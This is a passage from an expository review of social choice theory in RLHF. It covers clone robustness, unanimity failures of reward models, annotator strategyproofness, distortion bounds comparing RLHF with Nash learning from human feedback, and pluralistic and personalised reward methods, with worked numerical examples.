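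Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted loss is robust to approximate clones. A developer can set any limit on how much the rewards may change, however small, and adding a response will stay within it if the response is similar enough to an existing one. The two similar responses also get almost the same reward. The proof assumes that engineers know the true share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair, and that each annotator's opinion differs only slightly between similar responses.

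Z, the misspelt copy of Y, breaks the second assumption, because all 100 annotators prefer Y to Z even though the two texts are almost identical. Suppose X has a weight of ½, and Y and Z have ¼ each. If each response's comparison with itself counts as a tie, the weighted average support is 57.5% for Y and 55% for X, so Y still wins. Letting annotators report a near-tie between Y and Z would help more than the weights do.

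To try out the method, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model also played the annotators:

- 40% liked romance most, then art, then food.
- 30% liked food most, then romance, then art.
- 30% liked art most, then food, then romance.

One dataset of 1,000 comparisons used only these three topics. Another of the same size added descriptions about restaurants, which were near-copies of those about food. The researchers fitted small neural networks to both datasets. With the standard loss, adding restaurants changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art, but with the weighted loss, the average rewards barely changed.

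This simulation shows that the fault can persist when data have some of the messiness of real data, since each description appeared in only one comparison. But the researchers built in the conditions for the fault by simulating preferences that form a majority cycle, as in the table. They say that the case study does not show how common clones are in practice, and that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not divide so sharply by topic. They did not train a language model on either set of rewards, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is unknown.

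The guarantee also depends on how a developer measures similarity. Two medical answers that recommend 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug might have very similar embeddings, although the difference matters greatly to the patient. The weighted loss would then treat them as partly redundant. A response unlike any other gets a large weight, even if it differs only because it is nonsense. Procaccia and colleagues partly address this by repeating the test with a narrower space that leaves out many unreasonable responses, and they report similar results. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method changes the developer's task from finding duplicates to deciding when two responses count as close.

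Choosing a lottery instead of a ranking only partly solves the problem of clones. A maximal lottery is the distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact clones do not affect it, but approximate clones can, however close they are to the original.

### A preference that everyone shares

If every voter prefers one option to another, every standard voting rule ranks the preferred option higher. An idealised reward model does the same, because it can give each response whatever score fits best. A real reward model calculates all its scores with the same parameters, which lets it score new responses but also means that changing one score changes others.

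*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* introduces a simple version of this problem called linear social choice. The reward model scores each response by a weighted sum of its features, and each annotator ranks responses the same way, with their own weights. An aggregation rule must turn everyone's rankings into one set of weights, so it can return only a ranking that some set of weights produces. At least one such ranking always agrees with every unanimous preference, because any annotator's own ranking does.

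Ge and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a broad family of similar loss functions, can rank one response above another when every annotator prefers the second. The fitted model can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking, even though some set of weights would produce it. This happens even when every annotator ranks all the responses, so collecting more comparisons of the same responses would not help.

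Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain why with a small example in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Responses differ in clarity and warmth, and the only annotator cares twice as much about warmth. Response a scores 1 for clarity and 0 for warmth. Response b scores 0 for both. Response c scores −0.1 for clarity and 0.1 for warmth. The annotator ranks them a, c, b, placing c above b because its extra warmth outweighs its slightly lower clarity.

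Now suppose that the squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1, so that more weight on one feature leaves less for the other. Response a differs widely from b and c, mainly in clarity, so the best fit gives clarity a weight of about 0.998 and warmth only 0.055. These weights assign a higher probability to a's two wins than the annotator's own weights would. But they give c a reward of −0.09, below b's reward of 0, although the annotator prefers c to b.

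The problem can arise even without such a limit, because disagreement among annotators has a similar effect. If some annotators prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, a large gap between the two rewards produces a heavy loss on the comparisons it contradicts, so training keeps the weights small. Comparisons that involve large differences, or common kinds of difference, then have the most influence on how those limited weights are set. As a result, the model can fail to learn a unanimous preference based on a small difference.

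A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can also fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, if the networks' parameters have suitable limits. Three annotators are enough for it to fail in either case.

Their examples use more responses as the model becomes more flexible, however. For polynomials of degree d, they use d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. If a model is flexible enough to give each response any score, and every pair is compared equally often, it follows the Borda count and respects unanimity. Real reward models have far more parameters than those in the proofs, but they also learn from thousands of prompts at once. The theorems do not establish whether a particular reward model is flexible enough for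 its data.

Replacing each set of votes with the majority's choice doesn't solve the problem either. In linear social choice, this ensures that the model reproduces the majority's ranking if some set of weights can produce it. But Ge and colleagues prove that every rule based only on which side won each comparison sometimes violates unanimity. Such a rule treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one. If no set of weights fits all the majorities, the rule must overrule at least one, possibly a unanimous one.

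Ge and colleagues' own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, uses both kinds of information. It first requires the ranking to respect every unanimous preference, which economists call Pareto optimality. Among the responses that some set of weights can then put first, it chooses the one with the highest Copeland score, which is the number of head-to-head contests a response wins. It fills second place the same way, then third, and so on.

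They prove that this rule respects unanimity and reproduces the majority's ranking whenever some set of weights can produce it. A response that more than half the annotators rank first always comes first, and a winning response still wins if an annotator moves it up their ranking. The rule is also manageable to compute, because it only requires solving small linear optimisation problems, whose number grows with the square of the number of responses.

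The rule needs only the direction of each majority and a list of unanimous preferences, so annotators do not have to rank everything. But a single careless answer can break unanimity and remove the protection. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and did not set out to outperform existing RLHF methods.

Hollender and Kraiczy suggest changing the data while keeping the usual kind of training. They prove that, under certain assumptions, fitting a linear reward model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all kinds of difference between responses evenly and the differences are equally large. These conditions prevent any one kind of difference from dominating the fit. The result holds even for pairs of responses that were not in the data. It does not guarantee that the model follows majorities, and real data are unlikely to be so even. Still, developers can select or reweight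 comparisons more easily than they can replace the training method.

Hollender and Kraiczy think that unanimity matters more for a short list of principles than for a large group of annotators. Suppose each voter has an independent 95% chance of preferring the first of two responses. Three voters would all prefer it 86% of the time, but 100 voters would do so less than 1% of the time. When the voters are principles, a reward model that violates unanimity could give a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another. This would be a serious fault in Constitutional AI, where developers choose the principles to prevent such results.

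These two papers prove that the fault is possible but do not test for it in trained language models. The closest evidence comes from Buyl and colleagues, whose reward model sometimes went against a consensus of principles. However, the annotators did so even more often in the same dataset, so the model may have learned this from their choices. To isolate the fault, a researcher would need pairs on which many annotators all agree, and would have to rule out label errors and unfinished training as causes of any reversals.

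### Annotators who misreport their views

Averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate, as in the earlier example of maximum error rates, and taking the median can prevent this. Conitzer and colleagues make the same point about ratings. An annotator who would rate a response 3 out of 10, and expects two others to rate it 6, can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6.

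Using the median removes the incentive to lie only if annotators want each response's median rating to be close to their honest opinion. They may care more about which response wins. Suppose an annotator honestly rates response P at 7 and response Q at 6. Two other annotators rate P at 4 and 9, and both rate Q at 8. With honest ratings, Q has the higher median, by 8 to 7. If the first annotator instead rates P at 9, P's median rises to 9 and P wins.

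Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner without using chance, when at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order. Every such rule either always follows the preferences of one voter, called a dictator, or gives some voter a reason to misreport in some situation. Under the Borda count, for example, supporters of X could have helped it win by pretending to like Y least.

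Annotators can misreport strategically only if they have some idea of how others will answer. Conitzer and colleagues note that ignorance about other voters or the rule may reduce the incentive to misreport, but that developers often cannot guarantee this ignorance, much as keeping a system's design secret does not guarantee its security. People who give feedback online could also take part several times under different accounts. A campaign group in a public consultation about a chatbot's political answers has more reason to try these tactics than paid annotators, who have little to gain when they see only a few unrelated prompts.

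Researchers have proposed strategyproof training methods, in which nobody can gain by misreporting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes a 2026 paper by Kleine Buening and colleagues on annotators who manipulate the pairwise comparisons used in RLHF. Their method, Median-of-MLEs, takes a median of separately fitted estimates instead of pooling all the comparisons. It is only approximately strategyproof because its data are limited and noisy.

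*Algorithmic Impact* leaves aside the problem of estimating people's preferences and asks which rules would be strategyproof if everyone reported a full set of preferences. As in linear social choice, it assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. The deployed model faces a series of choices between two responses. For each choice z, let α_z be the first response's features minus the second's, and let p_z be the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact is

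ψ = the average of α_z · (p_z − ½) over all the choices.

A person's gain over a model that chooses at random is the sum of the numbers in ψ, each multiplied by that person's weight for the feature. Suppose the model faces two equally common choices, one between responses that differ only by 1 in clarity and the other between responses that differ only by 1 in warmth. Each number in ψ then lies between −¼ and ¼. Someone with a weight of 2 for clarity and 1 for warmth gains at most 0.75, which happens when the model always picks the clearer response in the first choice and the warmer response in the second.

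The paper uses this description to characterise every strategyproof rule. The other people's reports must determine a menu of possible impacts for each person, and the rule must give that person their favourite item on the menu. People cannot change their own menus, so a false report cannot get them anything they like more. This condition is difficult to meet because a single model must give everyone their favourite item from their own menu. The paper does not list all the rules that meet it, which is a long-standing open problem even for lotteries over a fixed set of options.

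Two kinds of rule do meet this requirement. One holds a separate vote on each choice the model might face. If each vote has only two options and the benefits add up across choices, nobody gains by voting for the response they like less. The other rule follows the preferences of one person chosen at random.

Both have the familiar drawback of ignoring how strongly people feel. Here that serves a purpose, because if strength of feeling could change the result, people would have a reason to exaggerate.

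According to *Algorithmic Impact*, ordinary RLHF can produce the same average impact as following a randomly chosen annotator. This happens, for example, if annotators always pick the response they prefer and all judge the same mix of comparisons, and the deployed model faces that mix too. The impacts match because the fitted model's average support for responses equals the support those responses received from annotators, which is also the condition behind the Borda theorem. Lying therefore changes only an annotator's own contribution to the average, and honest answers already make that contribution as good for them as possible.

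This protection depends on the model choosing responses with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If a developer trains it to give the highest-scoring response almost every time, a small change in the rewards can change most of its answers. Supporters of X could then gain by ranking Y last, so optimising harder against the reward model also makes strategic feedback more worthwhile.

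Neither Conitzer and colleagues nor *Algorithmic Impact* documents annotators who have distorted a trained language model in this way. Conitzer and colleagues give hypothetical examples. *Algorithmic Impact* uses real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems to illustrate how different rules affect people's welfare, but it does not measure how often people misreport. A developer could study misreporting by telling some annotators that their answers will shape a public chatbot and others that the answers are only for research, then comparing how often each group gives extreme ratings.

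## Whether comparisons reveal enough to serve everyone well

Even if every annotator answers honestly and the reward model fits all the answers, the data may not show which response would benefit people most on average. Casper and colleagues pointed out that comparisons do not record how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can reduce the average benefit. They found that RLHF can reduce it more than necessary, and that a method without a scalar reward offers the best possible guarantee against such losses.

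### Equal win rates, unequal benefits

In their model, each person gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. The chance that a person with utilities u picks y over z is

σ(η · (u(y) − u(z))).

The number η measures how closely choices follow utility. If people choosing between a response they value at 1 and one they value at 0 pick the worse one only 1% of the time, η is about 4.6.

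With this η, take ten people and two responses, a and b, in a simplified version of an example from the paper's proofs:

- One person values a at 1 and b at 0, and picks a 99% of the time.
- The other nine value a at 0 and b at 0.0475, and each of them picks b 55.4% of the time.

Responses a and b each win half of all comparisons, but a has an average utility of 0.1 and b only 0.043. In another group of ten, one person loves b and the other nine slightly prefer a. The win rates are the same, but b's average utility is now more than twice a's. A developer who sees only the win rates cannot tell the two groups apart, however many people of each kind give a comparison.

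Comparisons lose information about the strength of preferences because the logistic curve flattens as the gap in utility grows. The person who loves option a has a preference 21 times as strong as anyone else's, but moves the win rate only nine times as much.

Random choices reveal something about how strongly people feel. The nine people who barely care pick a almost as often as b, so their choices nearly cancel out. If everyone always picked the response they preferred, b would win 90% of the comparisons. The larger η is, the less the win rates reveal about how much people care.

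### How much average utility a method can lose

Distortion puts a number on the loss. Write U(π) for the average utility that people get from policy π. The distortion of a training method is

the maximum, over all populations, of [the highest achievable U(π)] / [U of the policy that the method produces].

A method with a distortion of 1 always finds the policy with the highest average utility, while one with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half that utility.

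Gölz and colleagues prove that if each annotator supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(η) = η / (4 · (σ(η) − ½))

when there are many possible responses. For large η this is about η/2. To see where the limit comes from, add 18 more responses to the first group's choices and suppose that everyone values them exactly as they value b. Every response still wins half its comparisons, so a method can only guess which of the 20 is a. A random guess yields an average utility of 0.046, and a would have given 2.2 times as much. As the number of responses grows, the ratio approaches 2.34, which is D(4.6).

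RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the base model ends up always giving the response with the highest Borda score. For large η, its distortion is at least about η and at most on the order of η². Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in comparisons, attains D(η) exactly. The paper's formulas give these values:

| η | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of NLHF, the best possible | Distortion of RLHF, at least | Distortion of RLHF, at most |
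|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

Older work on distortion assumes that voters always follow their preferences. Under that assumption, the Borda count and every rule that elects Condorcet winners have infinite distortion, and plurality voting, which few theorists recommend, does best among rules that do not use chance. Gölz and colleagues consider their version more useful for choosing between rules because its results are less extreme.

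Still, the ratio depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Adding 0.5 to every utility in the example with ten people would not change anyone's choices, but a would then be only 1.1 times as good as b. Averaging also assumes that utilities can be compared between people. The results are therefore better evidence of which method is safer than of how much benefit users of a real chatbot lose.

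### Maximal lotteries

*Jackpot!*, by Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues, proposed using maximal lotteries for alignment, which Peter Fishburn had developed systematically in 1984. A maximal lottery is the solution to a game in which two players each pick an option without seeing the other's choice. The player whose option wins a majority vote against the other gains points equal to the margin, and the other player loses as many.

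The 23 voters from earlier prefer A to B by one vote, B to C by three, and C to A by seven. A player's gains are therefore:

| Player picks | Rival picks A | Rival picks B | Rival picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | −7 |
| B | −1 | 0 | +3 |
| C | +7 | −3 | 0 |

A player who always picks the same option will lose to a rival who notices. The safe strategy is to pick at random, with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C that give the rival no profitable reply. For the average gain to be zero whatever the rival picks, the columns of the table require:

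- 7p_C = p_B, if the rival picks A
- p_A = 3p_C, if the rival picks B
- 3p_B = 7p_A, if the rival picks C

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the solution is the lottery given earlier, with 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C. B has the largest share because the only option that beats it does so by a single vote.

The maximal lottery is random only when there is no Condorcet winner. If one of the four voters who rank C, A, B switches to C, B, A, then B beats both of the others and its probability rises from 64% to 100%. When there are only two responses and 60% of annotators prefer one, the lottery always picks that one. A developer who wants to keep minority views in the output would do better to follow a randomly drawn annotator.

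### Nash learning from human feedback

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed NLHF in 2023. Engineers replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and predicts how likely an annotator is to prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a majority cycle. The engineers then look for the policy

π* = the π that maximises the minimum, over all rival policies π′, of P(π beats π′),

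where P(π beats π′) is the chance that an annotator prefers a response from π to one from π′. This is the same game with policies as the players, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. For one prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, as *Jackpot!* pointed out.

A language model can produce too many responses for anyone to write down the table of gains. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers instead approach the equilibrium by self-play, training a policy against earlier or current versions of itself. In a 2024 method by Gokul Swamy and colleagues, a single policy plays against itself by generating several responses, and the reward for each is the share of the others that it beats.

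That reward resembles a Borda score, but the mix of responses being compared changes as the policy learns. In the earlier example, 60 annotators rank X, Y, Z and 40 rank Y, Z, X. If the policy starts by giving all three equally often, Y scores best because it always beats Z. Z scores worst and soon becomes rare. Once Z makes up less than a fifth of the output, X scores higher than Y and eventually takes over. Ordinary RLHF keeps the original sample, so Y still benefits from beating Z even when the model has almost stopped giving Z.

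The proof that NLHF attains D(η) is short. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues also show that for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η · (u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η.

If u is a person's utility from the equilibrium policy's response and v is their utility from the best policy's response, the left side averages to at least zero over people and responses. A quarter of the equilibrium policy's average utility must therefore be at least ℓ times the best policy's. This means the best policy's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ), or D(η), times the equilibrium policy's.

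RLHF has no such protection, since the response with the highest Borda score may lose a direct comparison with the best one. But NLHF's better guarantee does not mean a better result for every population. Suppose that people always pick what they prefer, and that the 60 annotators value X at 1, Y at 0.9 and Z at 0, while the other 40 value Y at 1, Z at 0.5 and X at 0. NLHF gives X, with an average utility of 0.6, and RLHF gives Y, with 0.94.

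A later paper, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), tested NLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. The researchers simulated one comparison per person for training and measured utility with held-back ratings. In the worst-served group, NLHF's distortion averaged 1.28, so a single lottery chosen for that group would have given its members 28% more utility. The paper's own method, which can serve different groups differently, reduced this to 1.08. The test shows that a guarantee for the whole population can leave some groups noticeably worse off. It provides little evidence about how language models perform or whether real choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

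Brodkey and colleagues also prove that the loss is small when people nearly agree. Suppose one response gives people an average utility of 0.85, and giving each person their favourite response would raise the average to 0.9. With η at 4.6, an equilibrium policy delivers an average utility of at least 0.78, so its distortion is at most 1.09, compared with a worst case of 2.34.

### Staying close to the base model

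The penalty that keeps a policy close to the base model can make RLHF's worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η.

Their proof uses three responses, a, b and c. As an example, suppose η is again 4.6. Of 100 people, 96 value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while the other four value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The average utility is 0.21 for a and 0.04 for b. But b beats c 4.9% of the time, while a beats c 4.6% of the time. If nearly all the comparisons involving a or b are against c, the reward model rates b above a.

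This would not matter if the policy could give c. But suppose the base model almost never produces c and the penalty keeps it rare. Training can then only shift probability between a and b, and RLHF shifts it to b, which provides a fifth of the average utility of a. With η at 10, the same mistake occurs even if only two people in 10,000 love b, and a then provides about 500 times the average utility of b.

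NLHF avoids the mistake because it uses direct comparisons between a and b, and a wins 70% of them. Engineers need enough comparisons of that pair to estimate this rate. NLHF's distortion is at most D(η), measured against the best policy that is no further from the base model. Direct preference optimization has the same problem as RLHF.

How the developer pairs the responses also matters. For example, three equally large groups might all value a response at 0.33. A new response that gives one group 0 and the other two 0.49 each beats the old one in 51% of comparisons, although the average utility falls slightly. Another response can beat the new one in the same way, and so on down a chain of responses until the average is close to zero. If annotators mostly compare neighbours in this chain, the reward model gives the last response the highest reward, and RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.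 Gölz and colleagues see a similar risk in Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits the same model to users' comparisons of chatbots and picks new and highly ranked chatbots for comparison more often.

The exponential result depends on comparison data that look very different from the base model's output. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, examines how much this mismatch contributes, using a version of RLHF that caps the rewards. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one. For a typical strength of penalty, the capped version's distortion is on the order of η · B, ignoring logarithmic factors. B limits the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the base model's output. That logarithm is 2.3 if a response is 10 times as common in one as in the other, and 6.9 if it is 1,000 times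 as common. With no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is on the order of η, which is within a constant factor of NLHF's.

This weakens the case for abandoning scalar rewards. A developer can reduce the mismatch by collecting comparisons of responses from the model it is about to train, as OpenAI roughly did for InstructGPT. Reusing an old public dataset is riskier. Oko and colleagues conclude in their summary for a general audience that a mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

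### How often majorities form a cycle

The other argument for NLHF is that a scalar reward cannot represent a cycle. How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. Liu and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain under an assumption about how people's rankings vary.

If there are many annotators and every ranking is equally likely, any three responses have about a 9% chance of forming a cycle. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 60%. With 150 responses it is at least 99%. Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows, and a language model can produce a great many.

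Real rankings are less random than those in the calculation. If most annotators dislike rude or false answers, they will agree on many comparisons, and cycles will be rarer than calculated.

Counting cycles in an ordinary preference dataset is not enough to measure the rate in real data. With one annotator per comparison, chance alone can produce cycles, as it did 24% of the time in the example with X, Y and Z. Halpern and colleagues report no measured rate. The argument from cycles is therefore weaker than the argument from distortion, which applies even when there are no cycles.

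### Two comparisons from the same person

The limit D(η) holds for every method when each annotator gives only one comparison. A second comparison from the same person can reveal much more, because it shows which opinions the same people tend to hold.

If we add a response c to the first group of ten's options, and everyone values it exactly as they value b, every pair still splits evenly. Suppose each annotator compares a with b and then a with c. Someone who loves a will almost certainly pick it both times. If the annotators' random errors are independent, 27.7% of them pick a twice. If b were the response that one person in ten loves, only 25% would do so. Among 1,000 annotators, pooled win rates would not show this difference of about 27 people.

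Halpern and colleagues report two studies of this kind, one by Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues and the other by Luise Ge and colleagues. Both assume that a person's utility from a response is a weighted sum of the response's features. With one comparison per annotator, a developer cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. With two comparisons each, and under mild further conditions, the developer can work out how common each type of preference is. The developer can then maximise average utility, or pursue a goal that gives more weight to people who would otherwise do badly.

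Using this information may require giving up the principle, accepted by many voting theorists, that a method should not favour a response that loses every majority contest. Response a has the highest average utility, but a slight change to the numbers would make it lose narrowly to every other response. Most respected voting rules, including the Borda count and maximal lotteries, would not favour such a response. Gölz and colleagues prove that D(η) still limits any method that gives such a response no more than an equal share of the probability, even if each annotator supplies many comparisons. To do better, a developer must sometimes favour such a response because a few people need it badly.

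Collecting richer data need not take much more work. Two comparisons by one annotator take about as much work as one comparison by each of two annotators, though fewer people take part. OpenAI's annotators ranked up to nine responses to a prompt, so each supplied many linked comparisons, but fitting a single reward model pools these with everyone else's. Halpern and colleagues also describe a study by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues in which, under suitable assumptions, asking people to pick the best of three responses instead of the better of two reveals almost everything about how preferences vary. The time an annotator takes to choose can also indicate how strong the preference is, and software can record it without an extra question.

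## One shared model or several

A developer that knows how preferences vary from person to person could train several models, or one model that adapts to each user, instead of looking for the best compromise. People who want different answers could then each get the ones they want. The benefit would depend on how deeply people disagree.

### How deep the disagreement goes

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models in late 2023. The participants included roughly representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States. They wrote their own prompts, some on a subject of their choice, some about their values and some about matters that divide their community. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible"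 to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject, since one model did well on controversial topics and badly on ordinary ones. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because random samples of 100 people also disagreed about which of the top ten models was best.

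Kirk and colleagues then let small samples of people choose one model for everybody. In the American data, a model chosen by 100 men tended to suit the population less well than one chosen by a representative sample of 100 people. A model chosen by 100 white participants suited the population slightly better on average than the representative sample's choice, but it suited non-white participants less well.

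When Americans compared the most popular model with three others drawn at random, they rated it highest at most 45% of the time. That is a clear lead, since four equally good models would each win 25% of the time, but it also means that no model was the favourite in most comparisons. Someone who ranked the most popular model second may still have been quite content with it, so the figure doesn't measure how much people lose by sharing one model.

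*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by researchers at Meta, tested disagreement about values more directly. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The prompts were everyday requests, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. Most of the answers differed along one of two scales from earlier research on world values. One scale runs from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. For each prompt, participants chose between an answer from either end of a scale, a balanced answer and a language model's default answer.

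In all five countries the average participant was close to the middle, but many people fell clearly to one side on both scales. This is partly due to chance, because each person judged only about 14 prompts across the two scales, and someone who answered at random could also end up some way from the middle.

The language models varied much less. All 21 models tested gave English answers almost entirely on the side of reason and autonomy. Their range covered only 41% of people's scores. This matters for any method of aggregation, because annotators can only choose between the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model writes only secular answers, the comparisons will not show this difference.

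When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked it for four answers "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They also fine-tuned models towards each end of the two scales, using GPT-4o in place of annotators. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers beat the originals little more often than chance, while those trained on the varied sets won about 70–90% of the time.

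Meta used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 choices by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the choices are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator took part in 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. Researchers can therefore see how people disagree about the same answers and which opinions the same person tends to hold.

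### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from a theorem about groups with different preferences. If engineers fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, the resulting policy falls short of what would be best for a given group by at least

a constant × ε · (1 − η),

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how far its preferences stand out from those of the other groups. If there are two groups, with 80% and 20% of the population, this minimum loss is four times as large for the minority.

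In their method, engineers first sort the annotators into a chosen number of groups. They assign each annotator to whichever reward model best predicts that person's choices, refit each model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeat until the groups stop changing. They then train a single policy, adjusting it at each step in favour of the group with the lowest average reward.

The researchers tested this on Tulu 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences. The table shows one of three experiments. Accuracy is how often a single reward model predicted a group's choices. The win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answer over the original model's when judging by that group's preferences.

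| Training | Accuracy, first group | Accuracy, second group | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups of equal size | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| One reward, first group twice as large | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| One reward, first group ten times as large | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 58% | 60% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to make the reward model useless for the minority. The evidence that Chakraborty and colleagues' method fixes this is weaker. They appear to have trained it on groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with the single reward model for equal groups. The test used only 50 prompts, so a lead of eight percentage points amounts to about four answers.

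MaxMin-RLHF uses several reward models but still produces one shared policy, so it cannot give each group its ideal model either and only distributes the loss differently. Suppose 60 people firmly want answer y and 40 want y′. If the policy gives y with probability p, the groups' rewards are p and 1 − p, and the lower of the two is highest when p is one half. The result would be the same with 99 people against one, because the rule gives groups equal weight regardless of size. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the engineers divide the annotators.

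Finding the worst-served group also requires comparing rewards between groups, but a Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between rewards within each group. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would not change the model's predictions of that group's choices, but the group would probably never count as the worst served.

### Reproducing the split of opinion

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep the disagreement instead of settling it. They fit a small set of reward models r₁ to r_k, with weights α₁ to α_k that add up to 1. Each reward model votes for whichever of two responses it scores higher, and the share of the vote for y over z is

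p̂(y, z) = the sum of the weights α_j of all reward models with r_j(y) > r_j(z).

The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between p̂ and the real share of annotators who prefer y to z averages at most ε over prompts and pairs of responses from the base model.

The earlier example, in which 60 annotators rank X, Y, Z and 40 rank Y, Z, X, shows what this measures:

| | Prefer X to Y | Prefer X to Z | Prefer Y to Z | Average squared error |
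|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 60% | 60% | 100% | – |
| One ranking: X, Y, Z | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.107 |
| One Bradley–Terry model | 42% | 78% | 82% | 0.031 |
| Both rankings, equal weights | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.007 |
| Both rankings, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% | 60% | 100% | 0 |

Engineers can then train a policy on each reward model. A system could show users every policy's answers, pick the policy that fits a particular user, or draw one at random according to the weights.

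The number of reward models needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the size of the population. A random sample of k annotators would have an average squared error of at most 1/(4k), so 25 reward models could reduce the typical error to 10 percentage points. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues add one model at a time. They train the first on the annotators' split, train the next on whatever the first got wrong, and adjust the weights after each addition.

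They tried this on four datasets, three with human annotators and one with simulated preferences. Two to four reward models reproduced the split on new prompts better than any single ranking could, and the improvement levelled off at about six. But a single ranking is a weak baseline. As the table shows, an ordinary reward model can do better than a single ranking when its predicted probabilities are counted, so the gain over current practice may be smaller. The reward models in each set ranked responses differently, but the researchers did not train policies on them.

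The method does not need to know which annotator made which comparison, so it can be used on many existing datasets, but this also limits what it can recover. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. A developer who sees only the splits could end up with a policy that always gives B, though nobody in the first population ranks B first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which only richer feedback could remove.

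### A profile for each person

Personalised reward models use the information that pairwise calibration leaves out. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains two models together. A neural network converts a few of a person's comparisons into a list of numbers, z, and a reward model uses z to score responses for that person. The probability that the person prefers y to y′ is σ(r(y, z) − r(y′, z)). A new user answers a few questions, and the system estimates their z without further training.

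A few choices can be enough to tell what a user prefers if people fall into clear types. Suppose half of all users prefer detailed answers, half prefer short ones, and each user chooses according to type 80% of the time. After a user chooses one detailed answer, the chance that they are the type who prefers detail is 80%. After three in a row, it is 98%.

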